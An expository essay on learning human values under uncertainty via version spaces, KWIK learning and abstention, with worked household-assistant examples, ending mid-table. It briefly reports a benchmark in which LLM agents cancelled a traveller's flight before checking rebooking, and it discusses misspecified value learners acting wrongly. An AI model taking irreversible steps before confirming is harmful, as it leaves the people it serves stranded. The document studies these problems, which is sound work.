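# Acting only when all plausible value hypotheses agree: version spaces, KWIK learning and abstention

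## The problem and the basic ideas

An artificial agent that acts for people has to infer what they value from limited evidence, such as their instructions, past choices and ratings of outcomes. That evidence usually fits more than one account of their values. One cautious approach is to keep every account that fits, act only where they all agree, and otherwise abstain and ask a person.

The idea comes from machine learning. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented a method for finding all the rules consistent with a set of training examples. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that are allowed to decline to answer but not to answer wrongly, a framework now known as KWIK. In the 2010s AI safety researchers, including several at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the idea as a way to learn human values.

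*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the problem with an example. Designers train a system on records of real people, with high ratings for happy lives and low ratings for pointless suffering. They want it to learn, roughly, that happy people are valuable. The records fit that account, but they also fit one on which anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness is valuable. The two accounts differ only on a case missing from the records, a machine that imitates a happy person. A system that had settled on the wrong account might start building such machines.

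More data of the same kind would not help, because another million happy people would fit both accounts as well as the first thousand did. The data lack a case where the two accounts disagree, and the designers may never have thought to include one because the answer seemed too obvious to state. Soares therefore wants a learner that can notice where its data give it little information and ask its operators about the gap.

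### The terms

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate account of what people value. It takes the form of a function h that assigns to each action or outcome x a verdict h(x), such as yes or no, or in some models a number. The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of all hypotheses that the learner is able to consider. The designer fixes it beforehand, either by listing the hypotheses or, less visibly, by choosing a type of model. The *version space*, V, consists of the hypotheses in H that fit every answer received so far:

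V = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every case x that has received an answer y}

Before any answers arrive V is the whole of H, and each answer can only leave it as it was or shrink it.

Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent acts on a verdict only if every hypothesis in the version space gives that verdict. If the verdicts are numbers, they only need to be close. For example, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience, counts a case as ambiguous when the remaining hypotheses differ on it by more than a small tolerance ε.

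To *abstain*, written ⊥, is to give no verdict and take no action of one's own. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares this to a general practitioner referring a puzzling patient to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis can be far worse. In most of the models, the learner receives the right answer as soon as it abstains, so abstaining amounts to asking a question. Abstaining differs from refusing. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the verdict no, the agent has its verdict and declines the action without asking.

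The *disagreement region* is the set of cases on which at least two hypotheses in the version space differ. The MIRI talk illustrates it with four positive and four negative examples on a plane and four models that each classify all eight correctly. A new point that some models classify as positive and others as negative lies in the disagreement region, and the system should ask a person for its label.

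*Adversarial inputs* are cases that may arrive in any order, including the worst one for the learner, though no actual adversary need exist. Allowing for them means the theory need not assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which matters for an agent whose own behaviour affects what it meets next. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true function is one of the hypotheses in the class. Balsubramani explains why the unanimity rule is safe given realizability and correct answers. The true function fits every correct answer, so it always stays in the version space, and any verdict on which the whole version space agrees must be the true one.

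### A household assistant

Suppose a household assistant shops and pays bills for its owner, and its class holds three value hypotheses:

- h1: do what the owner asks.
- h2: protect the owner's health.
- h3: save the owner's money.

It meets three cases in turn. For each, the question is whether to spend the money.

| Case | h1 | h2 | h3 | What happens | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
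| Cheap vegetables, which the owner asked for | yes | yes | yes | The assistant buys them | {h1, h2, h3} |
| Cigarettes, which the owner asked for | yes | no | no | The assistant asks; the owner answers "no" | {h2, h3} |
| A gym membership, which the owner never mentioned | (gone) | yes | no | The assistant asks; the owner answers "yes" | {h2} |

The assistant can buy the vegetables without knowing which of its three hypotheses is right, because all three agree on this purchase. It asks no question, so it learns nothing and the version space stays the same.

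The hypotheses disagree about the cigarettes, so the assistant abstains and asks whether to buy them. Suppose the owner is trying to quit smoking, listed them out of habit, and answers "no". This contradicts h1, which is eliminated. The answer does not reveal whether the owner was thinking of health or money, so h2 and h3 both remain. Because these two agree about cigarettes, the assistant will skip them without asking the next time they are on the list.

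The two remaining hypotheses disagree about the gym, because it is good for the owner and costs money. The assistant asks again, hears "yes", and drops h3. Only one hypothesis is left, so the disagreement region is empty and the assistant will never ask another question.

The assistant asked twice, partly because of the order of the cases. If the gym had come first, h2 would have given yes, while h1 and h3 would have given no because the owner had asked for nothing of the kind. A single "yes" would then have removed both h1 and h3, and the assistant would have turned down the cigarettes without asking. A guarantee against adversarial inputs has to cover the worse order, which takes two questions for three hypotheses. Li and colleagues prove that for any finite class, the number of questions stays below the number of hypotheses, provided the answers contain no errors.

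### Picking the best fit, and averaging

Machine learning systems more usually choose the hypothesis that fits the data best and act on it. Suppose that before the cigarettes came up, the assistant had seen the owner approve fifty purchases, all of them requested, healthy and cheap. The three hypotheses fit this record equally well, so the choice between them depends on some other criterion, often simplicity. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, expect a trained classifier to find some very simple boundary that separates its examples. "Do what the owner asks" is arguably the simplest of the three rules, and an assistant that adopted it would buy the cigarettes without any sign that the decision had been in doubt. An assistant that happened to adopt h3 would correctly decline to buy them, but would later make the wrong decision about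 the gym.

An agent that makes this kind of wrong choice may never discover its mistake. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and wants the route with the lowest total cost out of three. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights that match everything it has seen. Those weights give the top route a cost of 14, but its real cost is 12. The agent therefore always takes the middle route and never sees evidence that its estimate is wrong. A learner that tracked which costs it could work out from its data would see that the top route contains a stretch whose cost is still unknown. It would then try that route, which risks little in this example. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, asking a person is the safer way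 to get the same information.

An agent that averages over the hypotheses gives each one a probability, rates the action under each, and acts if the weighted average rating is positive. For the cigarettes, suppose the three hypotheses are equally probable and the ratings are +10 under h1, −4 under h2 and −1 under h3. The average is 5/3, so the assistant buys them, although two of its three hypotheses count against the purchase. If the rating under h2 were −40 instead, it would decline. The decision depends on how large the ratings under one hypothesis are relative to those under another, which a record of yes and no answers doesn't determine. A majority vote avoids this problem of scale and correctly rejects the cigarettes by two to one, but it would also have rejected the gym by two to one if the gym had come first.

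An agent that averages over its hypotheses can also work out when a question is worth asking. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a robot that gives probability one half to each of two reward functions. One gives 10 for collecting some money, and the other gives 1 for fetching a stethoscope. The robot can visit a parent to learn which is correct, but loses 0.1 for each turn this takes. If it can collect only one of the two objects, and each earns nothing under the other function, then going straight for the money earns 5 on average, while asking first earns 5.5 minus the penalty for the detour. Asking is therefore better if the detour takes fewer than five turns. If the penalty were 1 per turn, the robot would go for the money without asking.

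The unanimity rule involves no such calculation. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure of h1 would still ask about the cigarettes, because h2 and h3 are still in the version space, and even a hypothesis with one chance in a thousand can block an action. This is wasteful for ordinary shopping, where averaging is the better policy. The case for unanimity applies to decisions where one error could be ruinous and nobody trusts the probabilities or the ratings enough to rely on them. A designer could make averaging similarly cautious by attaching a very large penalty to disaster, but the agent would then need to know which outcomes deserve the penalty, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

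### Three questions

Two questions about a household budget are no burden, but a limit of one fewer question than the number of hypotheses is a much weaker guarantee when a class contains billions of them. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyses a compromise in which the learner may make some mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions. The content of the questions also matters, and the unanimity rule itself does not put the important ones first. Soares imagines a system that asks its programmers about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

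This approach can fail if the true values are not among the hypotheses. The household assistant ended with h2 and will act on it from then on without asking. If the owner in fact cares about her health only up to a certain price, none of the hypotheses describes her, and the assistant can act against her values without asking. The MIRI talk treats this as one of the main problems with the approach, since a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the world may be too complex for any of them to describe. A larger class is less likely to omit the true values, but it also makes the assistant ask more questions. If we add a fourth hypothesis, on which the owner wants to support local shops, the assistant has to ask even before buying cheap vegetables from the supermarket.

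In the formal models, ⊥ is a harmless output, and the learner receives the right answer at once. Real agents often abstain partway through a task, when their earlier actions may already have done harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 large language models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a reason to stop. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of the pairs. Some agents stopped too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled before finding that no suitable seat was available, which left the traveller without a flight.

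These agents did not follow the unanimity rule, so their scores are not evidence for or against it. But the cancelled flight would be a problem for any agent that abstains, because asking a question helps only if the agent asks before taking an irreversible step. Waiting can also do harm. If an assistant asks whether it should call a doctor and gets no reply for an hour, its owner goes without a doctor for that hour.

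## From version spaces to the KWIK framework, 1977 to 2008

### Version spaces and their boundaries

Mitchell presented version spaces in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Such a program may have far too many consistent rules to list, so the method stores only the two edges of the version space. One rule is more general than another if it returns yes wherever the other does and in some further cases. The *most specific* boundary set holds the consistent rules that return yes in as few cases as possible, and the *most general* boundary set holds those that return yes in as many as possible. Every other rule in the version space lies between the two.

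Now suppose the household assistant has a different hypothesis class, in which each value hypothesis is a list of conditions that a purchase must meet. The possible conditions are that the owner requested it, it is healthy, and it is cheap. This gives eight hypotheses, from the empty list, which allows any purchase, to the list of all three conditions.

| Purchase | Owner's answer | Most specific list | Most general list |
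|---|---|---|---|
| (before any answers) | | requested, healthy, cheap | no conditions |
| Fresh fish: requested, healthy, expensive | yes | requested, healthy | no conditions |
| Crisps: requested, unhealthy, cheap | no | requested, healthy | healthy |

The fish shows that a purchase need not be cheap, which leaves four hypotheses. The crisps rule out the two under which they would have been approved. The remaining two, "healthy" and "requested and healthy", are also the two boundaries in this example.

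The assistant can apply the unanimity rule by checking only the boundaries. If every rule in the most specific set gives yes, so does every more general rule in the version space. If every rule in the most general set gives no, so does every other hypothesis in the version space. Otherwise, at least two hypotheses differ. The assistant can therefore buy apples that the owner requested and skip cigarettes, but it has to ask about a gym membership that nobody requested. With twenty possible conditions, the class would contain more than a million hypotheses, but the most specific set would still hold a single list of the conditions that every approved purchase has met.

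### Reliable and useful learning

A version space shows a learner where its hypotheses disagree, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how often they will. Rivest and Sloan (1988) provided such a guarantee in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They started from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In that model, examples come at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule that errs on less than a fraction ε of cases from the same distribution, so the rule may still be wrong about rare cases.

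Rivest and Sloan wanted a learner that never misclassifies a case, however rare. Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner *reliable* if every "Yes" or "No" its program outputs is correct. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they added a second one. The learner is *probably almost always useful* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its program outputs "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of cases.

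They achieve both by keeping every candidate that fits the examples and answering only when all of the candidates agree. A short calculation gives the number of examples this takes. Suppose there are K candidates, and call a candidate bad if it differs from the true rule on more than a fraction ε′ of cases. A bad candidate survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε′)^m. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most δ once

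m ≥ (1/ε′)(ln K + ln(1/δ)).

Each surviving candidate then differs from the true rule on at most a fraction ε′ of cases, so the cases on which at least one survivor differs make up at most Kε′. To keep the disagreement region within ε, the learner sets ε′ = ε/K. With 100 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 18,400 examples. A PAC learner that picked one consistent candidate would need about 185. The argument is crude and often overstates the difference, but it shows that a learner may need much more evidence to establish that all its candidates agree than to find one that is usually right.

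Rivest and Sloan's paper is mainly about learning concepts so complicated that a list of all candidates would be impossibly long. In their method, a teacher breaks the concept into simple parts and teaches them in order. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rules on who counts as a dependant. The learner first masters parts such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", then learns how they combine into the full definition. At each stage it discards any example on which the candidates for an earlier part disagree, so it never relies on an uncertain value. The finished program can output "I don't know" instead of guessing, for example when given an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. It can also identify which part of the definition caused the doubt, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that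 part.

The reliability guarantee covers every possible case, so it still holds when the distribution changes, but the usefulness guarantee does not, since ε measures only how often the program abstains on cases like those in training. An assistant trained in one household and moved to a very different one would still give no wrong answers, provided the right rule was among its candidates, but it might abstain on everything.

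### Known and unknown states in R-max

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, arrived at a similar distinction while working on a different problem, which was how an agent should decide when to use what it has learned and when to try something new. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave an algorithm that does both without explicitly choosing between them.

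The environment consists of N states. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. The agent labels every pair of state and action as known or unknown, and all pairs start as unknown. For an unknown pair, the agent's model assumes the highest possible reward, Rmax, followed by a move to an imaginary state where the agent receives Rmax at every step forever. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough, it labels the pair known and replaces the invented probabilities with the observed frequencies. It always follows the plan that looks best over the next T steps under this partly invented model.

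If such a plan keeps mostly to known entries, the model is accurate there and the plan is close to the best available. Otherwise, the agent has a good chance of reaching an unknown entry and learning something. Since the number of entries is finite, the learning has to end. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent comes within 2ε of the best average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The comparison covers only policies that reach their long-run average within about T steps. The number of steps can still be very large, because an entry becomes known only after at least (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ visits, which is 64 billion for N = 10 states, T = 10, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1.

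The R-max agent explores what it does not know, which is sensible only if exploring does no lasting damage. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss an agent whose first wrong action takes it to a state of very low value. No learner without prior knowledge could be expected to avoid this. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore regard their results as interesting mainly for environments where every state can be reached from every other.

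Li and colleagues kept R-max's labels but made its optimism optional. They noticed that several algorithms with efficient exploration all relied on separating what the agent had learned accurately from what it had not. They defined KWIK to specify what a learning algorithm must do to serve as the component that makes this distinction. The agent's response to an unknown case is a separate decision. An explorer may try it, while a cautious assistant may ask a person.

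### The KWIK protocol

A run of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment start with the same hypothesis class H, accuracy ε and failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks the true function h* from H, and does not reveal it.
3. The environment picks a case x and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
5. If the learner makes a prediction, it must lie within ε of the right answer y = h*(x). A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure. The learner receives no answer at this step.
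6. If the learner outputs ⊥, it observes the right answer, either exactly or with some noise.
7. The environment picks another case, and so on without limit.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of abstentions must be at most B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound, which is ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the quantities that describe H.

When the KWIK framework is applied to values, x is a possible action, y is how good that action is by the owner's standards, and ⊥ is a question to the owner. Step 2 assumes realizability, meaning that the true function lies in H. When it doesn't, Li and colleagues still want the bound on abstentions to hold, but they no longer require accurate predictions, and they leave open how to adapt the framework to that situation. The environment chooses adversarially in steps 2 and 3, so a guarantee has to hold for every function in H and every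 order of cases.

Step 5 is strict because an assistant that buys vegetables without asking never hears whether this was right. It cannot count on later feedback to expose an error, so it has to be right every time it acts without asking. The tolerance ε is the allowed error in a rating, and δ is the allowed probability that noisy answers mislead the learner. When answers are exact and the class is finite, a learner can set both to zero.

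The bound in the last condition limits the number of questions but not their timing, so a long period without questions is no evidence that learning has finished. A learner with a bound of twenty might ask nineteen questions in its first week and the twentieth ten years later, when an unfamiliar case arises.

### How KWIK differs from PAC and mistake-bound learning

Li and colleagues place their framework between PAC learning and the mistake-bound model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987. A mistake-bound learner must make a prediction for every input, and it sees the correct answer whenever it is wrong.

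| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | A fixed probability distribution | Any order, including the worst | Any order, including the worst |
| When the learner sees right answers | In an initial training period | After a mistake | After an abstention |
| Wrong predictions | A small share of cases | A limited total | None, except with probability δ |
| Quantity with a guaranteed limit | Training examples | Mistakes | Abstentions |

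The PAC guarantee no longer holds when an agent's own actions change the mix of cases it meets, but the KWIK guarantee still does. For example, an assistant that starts to do the cooking will face decisions about knives and allergies that were rare in its training data.

The mistake-bound model also handles such changes, but its learner finds out about a mistake only after making it. A mistake-bound assistant may buy the cigarettes and learn afterwards that it should not have. The bound may limit it to ten mistakes in its lifetime, but the assistant cannot tell beforehand which decisions will be mistakes.

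Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing wherever it would have abstained. Each guess replaces one abstention and adds at most one mistake, so the bound still holds. The conversion does not work in reverse, because a mistake-bound learner may be unable to tell its guesses from its sound predictions. For some classes, including lists of conditions like those in the shopping example, the KWIK bound is exponentially larger than the mistake bound.

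Other models already let a learner hold back or ask for labels. In selective sampling, the learner requests labels with a probability that changes over time, and the theory limits its *expected* number of mistakes. KWIK is stricter, requiring that with high probability the learner never makes a mistake. In apple tasting, the learner sees feedback only when it predicts one particular label, just as a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Li and colleagues object that this combines requesting information with making a particular prediction. An assistant in this model could learn whether a purchase was acceptable only by making it, whereas in KWIK it could output ⊥ and find out without acting.

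### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class and exact answers, the unanimity rule is itself a KWIK algorithm, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm. It starts with V = H. For each case x it collects the set of outputs that the remaining hypotheses give:

L = {h(x) : h ∈ V}

- If L contains one output, the learner predicts it.
- If L contains two or more, the learner outputs ⊥, receives y, and removes from V every hypothesis with h(x) ≠ y.
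- If L is empty, no hypothesis is left, and the true function was not in H.

The learner never errs, because h* always stays in V and any output on which the whole of V agrees must be h*(x).

Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from V. When the learner abstains, L contains at least two different outputs, and at most one of them can equal y, so at least one hypothesis gave a wrong output. V starts with |H| hypotheses and always contains h*, so the learner can abstain at most |H| − 1 times, which is the KWIK bound.

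Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight based on which customers are present. There are 2ⁿ possible groups, and a learner that memorised the answer for each group might have to ask about all of them. With 20 customers, that is 1,048,576 questions. But there are only n(n − 1) = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm asks at most 379.

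The algorithm will usually ask far fewer than 379 questions. Suppose the first group consists of Ann and Bob. A fight means that one of them is the instigator and that the peacemaker is one of the other 18 customers, which leaves 36 of the 380 hypotheses. A quiet evening leaves the other 344. The bound of 379 covers the worst case, in which each answer removes only one hypothesis. It also limits only the number of questions, not the amount of computation. The algorithm as stated has to check every remaining hypothesis on every case, which is feasible for 380 hypotheses but not for the enormous classes that a realistic account of human values might need.

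Infinite classes can still have small bounds if their members share enough structure. Li and colleagues consider functions that give the distance from an unknown point on a plane. The point could be the owner's ideal combination of room temperature and lighting, and the distance her discomfort at any other setting. Suppose that, on suitable scales, she reports a discomfort of 5 at (0, 0) and 5 again at (6, 0). Her ideal must then be either (3, 4) or (3, −4). The assistant does not know which, but it can predict a discomfort of 4 at (3, 0), because both candidates give that number. The two candidates also agree at every other setting on the line through the first two. Only a setting off this line calls for a third question, and the answer identifies the ideal point, so three questions are enough even though there are infinitely many hypotheses.

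### Unknown weights

We can read the navigation problem from the first section as a problem about unknown values. An assistant plans the same journey for its owner every day, choosing among three routes. It describes each stretch of a route by three features, say walking, waiting and being outdoors. The owner's dislike of a stretch is the weighted sum of its features. The assistant knows the features but not the true weights, which are w = [1, 2, 0]. The owner therefore minds waiting twice as much as walking and does not mind being outdoors.

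| Route | Stretches | True cost | Cost under [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four of [1, 1, 1], two of [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [0, 1, 1], one of [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper by Li and colleagues first gives the cost of the bottom route as 15, but its own derivation gives 14, as do the weights.)

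The assistant begins with the middle route, which has the fewest stretches, and observes that a [1, 1, 1] stretch costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] stretch costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations perfectly, and a best-fit learner that adopts them never leaves the middle route. Its weights for waiting and being outdoors are wrong, but more journeys along the middle route can't correct them because they reveal only the sum of the two weights.

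The version space contains all the weights consistent with the first journey. The two observations require w₁ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2, so these weights have the form [1, 2 − s, s], where s can be any number. They all give the middle route a cost of 13 and the bottom route a cost of 14, even though the assistant has never taken the bottom route. The cost of the top route is 12 + 2s. The best-fit learner's weights correspond to s = 1, while the true weights correspond to s = 0. The top route is best when s is below ½, so the assistant cannot tell which route is best without finding out more about s.

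Linear algebra lets a learner find such gaps without checking infinitely many hypotheses. The untried stretch [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. In general, the learner can predict the cost of any stretch whose features are a linear combination of those it has observed. The features [0, 0, 1] are not such a combination, so that stretch's cost could be anything and the learner outputs ⊥.

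In the paper, the agent then provisionally assumes that the unknown cost is zero, in the spirit of R-max. The top route now appears to have the lowest total cost, so the agent tries it and finds that the unknown cost is zero. A more cautious assistant could ask its owner how much she minds being outdoors. Either way, the learner then has three independent observations, which determine all three weights.

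The same reasoning gives the KWIK bound. The learner abstains only when the new feature vector is not a linear combination of earlier ones, so each abstention adds an independent vector. A d-dimensional space contains at most d independent vectors, so the learner can abstain at most d times. An owner whose values consist of 100 unknown weights would be asked at most 100 questions, even though there are infinitely many possible sets of weights. This assumes that the assistant has the right list of features, that the owner's values are a weighted sum of them, and that she answers with exact numbers.

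### Noisy answers

The enumeration algorithm requires perfectly consistent answers, which people do not give. If an owner approves of a certain purchase nine times out of ten but says no on the day the assistant asks, the algorithm permanently discards the hypothesis that describes her correctly. When answers are noisy, a learner has to collect several before it can rule out a hypothesis.

The simplest case that Li and colleagues treat is a biased coin. There is only one question, and the learner wants the probability p of heads to within ε. Suppose the owner likes music on some evenings and not on others, with no visible pattern, and the assistant wants to know how often she does. It abstains and asks each evening, and takes the average of the answers. The Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value, shows that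 the average is accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ after

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

answers. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 185, whereas a single exact report of p would have been enough. Greater accuracy is expensive: ε = 0.01 takes 18,445 answers. Greater confidence is cheap by comparison, since reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, only raises 185 to 415.

Noise adds more abstentions when there are several weights to learn. For a weighted sum of d features, Li and colleagues cite an algorithm by Strehl and Littman with a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that the formula omits logarithmic factors. The algorithm estimates the weights by least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to scattered points. It predicts only when it has enough earlier observations close to the new case and those observations are suitable for a least-squares estimate. Otherwise it abstains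 and collects another noisy answer.

Without noise, doubling the number of features doubles the bound. With noise, the same doubling multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the expression d³/ε⁴ equals ten million, compared with ten questions in the exact case. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a typical run might need far fewer questions. But the guarantee is of little use to an assistant that has to ask a person.

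### Combining learners

A designer can often build a KWIK learner for a complicated problem out of simpler ones. If the cases fall into separate subjects, such as food, money and visitors, the designer can assign a learner to each subject and pass each case to the learner for its subject. The combined learner's bound is then the sum of the individual bounds. To keep the overall chance of failure below δ with k learners, each has to meet the stricter limit δ/k.

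Li and colleagues show that R-max and similar algorithms have this form. An environment with n states and m actions has n²m transition probabilities, one for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. Estimating each one is a coin problem, and combining the coin learners gives a bound of order (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ). For outputs with several components, such as an action's effects on health and savings, a related construction runs one learner per component and abstains whenever any of them does.

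The *union algorithm* is for a designer who does not know which type of hypothesis is right. It takes k classes, each with its own KWIK learner, and assumes only that one of the classes contains the true function. For each case it consults all of the learners, and it abstains if any of them abstains or if two of them predict different answers. It then passes the right answer to the learners that abstained and permanently removes any learner whose prediction was wrong.

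Li and colleagues give a numerical example that we can apply to a heating dial. One theory says the owner's discomfort is the distance between the setting and an ideal setting. The other says discomfort is a linear function of the setting. The assistant asks about settings 2 and 8 and learns that her discomfort is 2 and 4, respectively. Exactly one version of each theory fits these answers. The distance theory puts the ideal setting at 4, while the linear theory has a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of 4/3. For setting 1, the distance theory predicts a discomfort of 3 and the linear theory predicts 5/3. A learner using either theory alone would be certain of its prediction, but one of the two must be wrong because its class of hypotheses does not contain the truth. The assistant asks about setting 1, learns that the discomfort is 3, and rules out the linear theory.

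An abstention occurs either when an individual learner abstains or when all the learners make predictions but disagree. The individual learners can abstain at most B₁ + … + B_k times in total. Each disagreement removes at least one learner, and the learner whose class contains the truth always stays, so there can be at most k − 1 disagreements. The total number of abstentions is therefore at most (k − 1) + B₁ + … + B_k. (The paper's formula mistakenly has 1 − k, but the argument beside it gives k − 1.) For the heating dial, this allows 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 questions. The assistant needed only three because the answers to its first two questions each taught both learners.

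When yes-or-no answers are noisy, one answer that contradicts a learner is no longer enough to rule it out, so the *noisy union algorithm* keeps a running error total for each learner. For two hypothesis classes, it runs each learner at the stricter accuracy ε/4. If their predictions lie within ε of each other, it predicts the midpoint. One of the learners is within ε/4 of the truth, and the midpoint is at most ε/2 from that learner's prediction, so the result is off by at most 3ε/4. If the predictions are further apart, the algorithm abstains and adds each learner's squared error to its total. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such disagreements, it can discard the learner with the larger total, which is very probably the wrong one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,276 abstentions, in addition to those of the individual learners.

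Li and colleagues stack these constructions into a four-level learner for environments whose state consists of several variables, when the agent does not know which variables influence which. Coin learners at the bottom estimate the probabilities, the two middle levels divide the learning by situation and by variable, and a noisy union at the top selects the right pattern of influences. Each level's guarantee follows from that of the level below.

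Each class at the bottom still needs its own argument, such as counting hypotheses, intersecting circles or counting independent vectors. Li and colleagues knew of no single measure of a hypothesis class that would give its KWIK bound. They also had no general method for turning a learner that needs exact answers into one that tolerates noise.

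## How often a learner must abstain

### One exception among a million

Learners for weighted sums and distances need to ask only a few questions because each answer settles many other cases. Some very simple classes lack this structure, and for them the enumeration algorithm's limit of |H| − 1 abstentions is the best guarantee for a learner that must never make a mistake.

Sayedi and colleagues give the example of *singletons*. Each case is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ cases, and each hypothesis assigns yes to exactly one of them and no to the rest. Suppose each new case is different and the answer is always no. Each answer rules out only the hypothesis that assigns yes to that case. The answer for the next case could still be yes, so the learner abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times before a single hypothesis is left. A learner that is allowed one mistake never has to abstain, because it can predict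 no until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals which case is the yes.

In the corresponding class of value hypotheses, the owner permits the action in every situation except one, and each possible exception is a separate hypothesis. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 1,048,576 situations, and an assistant that must never be wrong may have to ask about 1,048,575 of them. An assistant allowed one mistake asks nothing, but its mistake is to act in the only situation where the owner forbids it. A designer recreates this artificial-looking class by taking any plausible rule and adding every version of it with a single exception, which is hard to avoid if the class is supposed to leave nothing out.

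Sayedi and colleagues note that conjunctions cause the same problem. The lists in the shopping example are conjunctions, since a purchase must meet every condition on the list. Suppose the owner insists on all three conditions (requested, healthy and cheap), and the purchases arrive in order of how many they meet. The first meets none, and the owner's "no" rules out only the empty list. The next is requested but neither healthy nor cheap. This "no" rules out only the list "requested", because every other remaining list includes a condition the purchase fails. Each later "no" also rules out just one list, so the assistant asks seven questions to find the right list among eight. With 20 conditions, it could again ask 1,048,575 questions.

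An assistant that may make mistakes can learn such a list far more efficiently. It starts with all 20 conditions and buys only what meets every condition still on its list. When it learns that the owner would have approved a purchase it refused, it deletes the conditions that purchase fails. It deletes at least one condition after each mistake, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. These are all refusals of acceptable purchases, so it never buys anything the owner would have rejected.

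Sayedi and colleagues also show that |H| − 1 is tight whenever every group of two or more hypotheses from the class has some case on which exactly one member differs from all the rest. An adversary can present that case, give the answer that the rest predict, and so remove one hypothesis per question. Spending limits meet this condition. If the owner's limit is one of a million possible amounts, an adversary can start with the lowest price and work upwards, so that each "yes" eliminates one limit. An assistant that chose its own questions would start in the middle and need only 20 questions, but in these models the environment chooses the cases.

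### Trading mistakes for questions

A learner never has to abstain if it always predicts with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each mistake then removes at least half of them, so a learner that starts with a million hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues looked for guarantees between this approach and KWIK by allowing at most k mistakes and minimising abstentions.

Suppose k = 1 and the class holds a million hypotheses. For each case, the learner counts how many hypotheses answer yes and how many answer no. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 members, the square root of a million, the learner predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake means that the minority was right, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The learner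 then switches to the enumeration algorithm and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times, for a total of at most 2,000 abstentions.

The calculation resembles the well-known egg-drop puzzle, in which someone has two identical eggs and must find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, they would have to try every floor from the bottom up. A second egg lets them skip floors with the first and, after it breaks, test the floors in the gap one by one. Dropping the first egg from every tenth floor takes at most 19 drops. Starting with a gap of 14 floors and shrinking it by one each time reduces the maximum to 14, because fewer floors are left to check if the first egg breaks late. Floors correspond to hypotheses, drops to abstentions and broken eggs to mistakes, and a budget of k mistakes corresponds to k + 1 eggs. A learner that similarly adjusts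 its threshold as it goes along reduces its bound from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

For a general budget k, the learner starts with the threshold |H|^(k/(k+1)) and recalculates it after each mistake from the number of hypotheses left and the mistakes still available. With k = 2 and a million hypotheses, the threshold is first 10,000 and later 100. The learner abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake, 100 times between the first and the second, and 100 times after that. In general, the number of abstentions is at most

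(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Most abstentions for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
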